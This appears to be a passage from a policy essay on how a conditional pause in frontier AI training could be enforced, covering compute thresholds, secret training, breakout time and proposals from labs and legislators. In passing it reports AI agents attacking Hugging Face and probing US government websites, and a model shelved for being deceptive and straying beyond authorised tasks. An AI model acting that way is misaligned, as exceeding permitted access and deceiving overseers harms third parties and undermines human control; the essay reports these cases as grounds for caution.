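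A cap on compute is therefore likely to become harder to police even if inspectors improve. Limits based on what a model can do would not weaken in this way. Pachocki has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. An employee of the evaluator METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), considers this much better than limiting compute alone because efficiency gains matter so much. But inspectors can measure this loss only for models they know about, and Kaplan points out that it does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

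### What gives way first

If the United States halted alone, foreign rivals would probably be the first serious threat to the halt. If the American lead is six to nine months and rivals kept between half and all of their present pace, they would catch up in six to eighteen months. The government would come under pressure before then, as each new Chinese release narrowed the gap. Cheaper training would matter less over such a short period, because known American companies own most of the relevant chips and auditors could work inside those companies. If Chinese progress depends much more on American models than this estimate assumes, the halt might last three years.

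Under an international halt that included China, the lead over China would no longer limit how long the halt could last, and secret training would probably become the main threat. Suppose, as a guess, that inspectors can find projects that use thousands of chips but start to miss those that use 800, which draw about half a megawatt. A project of that size could match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today after two years at the full rate of efficiency gains, or four years at the half rate. If only models that took ten times as much compute were dangerous enough to worry about, the project would need another fifteen months at the full rate, or about two and a half years at the half rate.

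Sharing research could shorten these periods. Plan A, an international proposal from Lifland and his co-authors, would make advances in training methods public. They reason that governments would be monitoring every cluster big enough to exploit those advances. A commenter replying to backslashN concluded from Anthropic's figures that covert projects would be easier than Lifland and his co-authors had assumed, and that a pause could not last as long. Keeping the methods secret would slow hidden projects but make it harder for the parties to check each other's research.

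## What terms could keep a conditional AI pause enforceable?

The drafters of an AI halt have little control over how quickly training gets cheaper, but they can choose what the halt forbids, what would end it, who decides whether that has happened, and what the parties may do if an outsider catches up. Terms proposed so far range from a 14-day wait to a permanent ban. OpenAI has twice stopped training on its own.

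### From six months to no fixed end

The 2023 open letter called for a public, verifiable stop of at least six months, during which laboratories would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium, but no leading laboratory stopped and no government required them to.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, proposes a pause with no end date. It wants a treaty, overseen by an international agency, to stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. Anyone can now download models well above that level, so a halt at GPT-4's level would no longer keep AI capabilities where they were in 2023.

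### What people proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company also said it would bring governments and rival companies together to find out whether a coordinated slowdown could work. The 1,171 laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July likewise asked for the tools to slow down, not an immediate slowdown. A personal blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), objects that a pause would be convenient for Anthropic, whose billions in revenue would continue while its competitors stopped.

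In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out four options for the American government:

- Companies temporarily stop improving frontier models. This is a stopgap until better rules are ready.
- Training resumes, but companies must spend at least, say, 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish.
- Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
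- Outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates, and the government caps it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

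Six days later, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the incentive model, a company that broke the accord would lose little beyond its reputation and its rivals' restraint, and the accord's terms don't include a slowdown by those rivals.

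Amodei calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but his second essay proposes something close to a conditional pause on individual models (summarised by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Government or licensed testers could block a model's training as well as its release, and a model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety. Companies would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

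In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as confidence in safety methods grew, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026).

| Proposal | What stops | Until when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse |
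| PauseAI | Training beyond GPT-4 | AI is safe and under democratic control | An international agency |
| AI Futures Project's stopgap | Improving frontier models | Better rules are ready | US government |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The most advanced AI development | Federal safety rules exist | A new federal department |
| Legal waiting period | Using a new model to improve AI | 60 to 90 days have passed | An agency could extend it |
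| Anthropic's own waiting period | Using a new model to improve AI | 14 days have passed | Anthropic |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Going further beyond human ability | Safeguards are adequate | Laboratories, by agreement |

### What companies promised and what they did

In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran the safety measures the policy required. A footnote allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up recklessly. Under the October 2024 version, which widened this exception, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection, because its own model would then add little to the risk.

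In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise. Under the new version, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The exception for rivals, which had been in a footnote less than three years earlier, was now a condition of the promise. Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

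OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed similarly. The December 2023 version barred further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI added that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the decision and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

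The companies have nonetheless held back at times. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. This shows that a company will give up a launch when a replacement is close, but a long pause would be a much larger sacrifice.

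OpenAI first halted training in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). In late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, OpenAI said it had paused training again. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

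Training restarted on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives the length of the stop as 11 days, which would mean it began several days before OpenAI announced it. OpenAI tightened security and barred internet access before resuming, but did not disclose the restart until 23 October (Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). Anyone relying on its announcements would have thought for three weeks that the pause was still in effect.

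Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. He estimates that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, so a complete six-week stop would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Its shares rose about 8% that morning, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

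### A date or a condition

If a pause has a fixed end date, everyone can prepare to resume. Britain laid down two battleships the day after the naval limits ended, and AI companies could likewise have their code and data ready to use as soon as the pause ends.

Ending a pause on a condition makes its last day harder to predict, but the condition has to be one that people can meet. The gain-of-function pause was to last until officials adopted a policy, and even that took more than three times as long as planned. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same kind of condition. PauseAI's condition is harder to meet, because researchers may never be able to prove that a very capable system is safe.

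Critics object that a conditional pause may never end, in which case people would go without the medical and scientific advances that Amodei expects from AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone can reply that the pause should last as long as the danger does. The two sides disagree about how large the risk is, and the wording of an agreement can't settle that disagreement.

Drafters could compromise by having the halt end after three years unless legislators renew it. This would again give developers a last day to prepare for, although in the earlier example of a repeated three-year halt, complying was still the better choice as long as the chance of renewal was above 25%. The certifying body would also face pressure to declare success before the deadline.

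Short waiting periods avoid the enforcement problem of a long pause, but they may achieve little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that Anthropic loses control of its AI after six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days for each generation would then gain 84 days in total. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, and waits of nine months would gain four and a half years.

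These figures are upper limits, because researchers keep working with older models during the wait. The evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If Anthropic gave up all AI help for 14 days, it would therefore lose about a week of progress, or six weeks over six generations. The loss would be larger if AI did most of the research.

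### Who certifies the condition

So far, the companies have judged for themselves whether their conditions for resuming were met. OpenAI decided when it was confident enough to resume, and Anthropic will extend its delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The emails about the Wuhan experiments show the weakness of this arrangement, since officials in that case largely relied on assurances from the person who wanted to do the work.

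Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would know more than those officials did. But they might come to depend on the company's goodwill, and few people outside the labs have the skills to do the work. A government certifier has its own incentives. Canada, for example, reopened its cod fishery after scientists had lowered the benchmark for a critical stock, and political advisers saw it as a victory. It would be harder to end an AI pause by lowering the standard if the terms named the tests in advance and required a separate body to approve any changes.

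Certifying a level of risk is harder still. Lifland and colleagues suggest, as an example, a limit of 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Assessors have no record of past catastrophes to help them tell 1% from 3%, and Lifland and colleagues concede that such subjective judgements leave room for government malice or incompetence.

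### Continuing and leaving

An AI pause that continued by default would stay in force if the legislature deadlocked, as the zero quotas on whaling did when the whaling commission deadlocked. It would also be more likely to continue after it had served its purpose, so default renewal suits a halt that ends on a condition officials can realistically meet.

A conditional pause would not hold a party determined to leave, as Japan was when it renounced the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934, so the notice period matters. Because AI companies could resume training very quickly, notice would help only if the limits and inspections stayed in force until the notice period ended. That would give the other parties time to negotiate or respond.

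Amodei wants federal AI law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If a large state had its own pause law, that law would still support the halt after a new president or Congress removed the federal one. But companies would object to following different rules in different states, and a state can't negotiate with China.

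### Exemptions

Almost every proposal exempts safety research. Anthropic's waiting period, for example, allows safety and security staff to use a new model immediately. But much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more capable, so a company could describe ordinary development as safety work, much as Japan operated a whaling fleet under research permits.

Lifland and colleagues try to avoid arguments over what counts as safety work by having auditors check whether the research is published. A company could count research as safety work only if it published nearly all the code and results, so it would have little reason to disguise valuable advances this way. However, rivals and secret projects could read the results too.

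Their example would also be hard to verify. If companies must devote 70% of their compute to customers and 25% to published safety research, at most 5% remains for everything else. Dean and Larsen's audits would measure these shares only to within about 6%, so a company could use twice its allowance for capabilities research and auditors couldn't be sure it had broken the rule.

### Help for those who lose

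The AI Futures Project's stopgap would give companies some compensation by letting them keep selling access to their existing models. This would help established companies much more than chip suppliers, start-ups without a product, or lenders who had counted on growth. A government could help some of those who lose out by renting idle chips for safety research.

Support can also keep people waiting for the halt to end, as Canada's payments to cod fishers did. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security and is moving more than 100 others. They have reason to back the pause while their new work is going well, but they could return to their old jobs within days. China secured lasting compliance on the Yangtze partly by taking boats out of use. The equivalent for AI would be to dismantle chips or convert them permanently. That would be enormously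 expensive, and voters may not want to compensate some of the world's richest companies for it.

### When an outsider advances

The clauses about rivals in the companies' frameworks address a real problem, since a halt that only one side keeps seldom lasts. But a loosely worded clause could let any rival end the halt. American law has allowed nuclear testing to resume if another state tests, yet presidents did not resume it after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested. None of those tests threatened the American lead.

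An AI pause could have a narrower clause, which would let the parties resume development only if an independent body confirmed that an outsider's model exceeded the limit, and then only up to that model's level. OpenAI's 2025 conditions are a partial precedent, although OpenAI would apply them itself. Confirmation can be hard, as the disputed Chinese nuclear test of 2020 shows. Companies that wanted to resume would also have reason to exaggerate what Chinese laboratories could do. Testers could examine an open-weight model directly, but they would know much less about a model that a Chinese company used only internally.

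Trump has said that the United States won't be "putting on brakes" while it leads China. Häggström thinks companies should still "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it. The two unilateral Soviet test halts each lasted less than two years, which counts against SURA as a way to keep AI at its present level. But its supporters could accept a short halt if it persuaded governments to act, and the first Soviet halt did put pressure on Washington to negotiate.

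### Breakout time

Most proposals set the limit at a level of ability or computation. An alternative is to base it on *breakout time*, an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded violator would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. It has to be longer than the time inspectors need to detect the violation plus the time governments need to stop it.

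A proposal published before the Trump–Xi summit in September 2026 aims for a breakout time of two to three years. Its author expects such estimates to be badly wrong at times, and would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. The parties could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or by letting each organisation hold fewer chips. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would tighten either limit.

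Suppose a violator has a fixed number of chips and its methods improve sixfold a year. It would need two years to reach the dangerous level if it started with a model 36 (6²) times short of that level in effective training compute, and three years if the model were 216 (6³) times short. If help from AI doubled the speed of research, the violator would close the 36-fold gap in one year instead of two. Permitting a strong model therefore shortens the breakout time in two ways, because the violator starts closer to the dangerous level and can use the model to speed up its research.

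The main objection is how much the parties would have to give up. The author thinks AI could be one to two years from improving itself without human help, so a breakout time of two to three years would mean destroying some of the strongest models. Those models are among the companies' most valuable assets, and nobody could destroy the open-weight models people have already downloaded. As Downs and his co-authors found with tariffs, deeper cuts require heavier punishments to enforce.

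A long breakout time does not stop a party from openly leaving an agreement. The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after a change of president, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

### A threshold that falls on schedule

A compute threshold is easier to measure than breakout time, but it has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold that starts at T₀ and keeps blocking the same capability must be

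T(t) = T₀ × 6⁻ᵗ

after t years. It halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln 6 months, or about every 4.6 months. A limit of 10²⁶ operations on 1 January would have to be 5 × 10²⁵ by about 20 May and 2.5 × 10²⁵ by early October.

Legislatures rarely revise technical rules that often. The table shows how much too high the threshold would be just before each revision, for several rates within the range Ho and colleagues consider possible.

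| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold must halve every | Excess just before a yearly revision | Excess just before a quarterly revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 9.3 months | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 6 times | 1.6 times |
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 9 times | 1.7 times |
| 50-fold | 2.1 months | 50 times | 2.7 times |

The drafters could instead write the sixfold schedule into the law and let a technical body adjust it. If the true rate were ninefold, the threshold would be 2.25 times too high after two years and would let dangerous models through. If the true rate were 2.4-fold, perhaps because the halt had slowed research, the threshold would be six times too low. It would then block work that the drafters meant to allow, which would give more people a reason to oppose the halt.

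Even a correct schedule eventually creates such opponents. In its third year, the falling threshold would cover projects small enough for a university, and regulators would need to inspect far more places. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wants the whole industry to share a limit on measured ability. Such a limit would not need to fall in this way, but inspectors would still need a compute threshold to decide which data centres to search.

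### Resuming in steps

Ending a pause in steps would keep companies from releasing the whole overhang at once. Altman and Brockman's limits would do this by requiring adequate safeguards before each step up. But moving in steps doesn't guarantee caution. Canada's cod quota also rose in steps after 2024, and it more than tripled in two years.

Suppose regulators let effective training compute triple every three months after a two-year halt. At the full rate of efficiency gains, the overhang would be about 225 times, and companies would need more than three years to catch up with what they could have been training, because chips and methods would keep improving by a factor of about two every three months. If that improvement stopped, five triplings would cover the overhang in a little over a year. At the half rate of efficiency gains, with improvement continuing, companies would need about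 17 months.

Companies would probably see a three-year resumption as part of the pause and lobby to skip steps. If regulators allowed fivefold steps instead, the resumption would take about 17 months at the full rate, but each new model would be further from anything safety researchers had studied. Limiting chip production during the halt would reduce the overhang and make smaller steps more tolerable, but chipmakers would then oppose the halt too.
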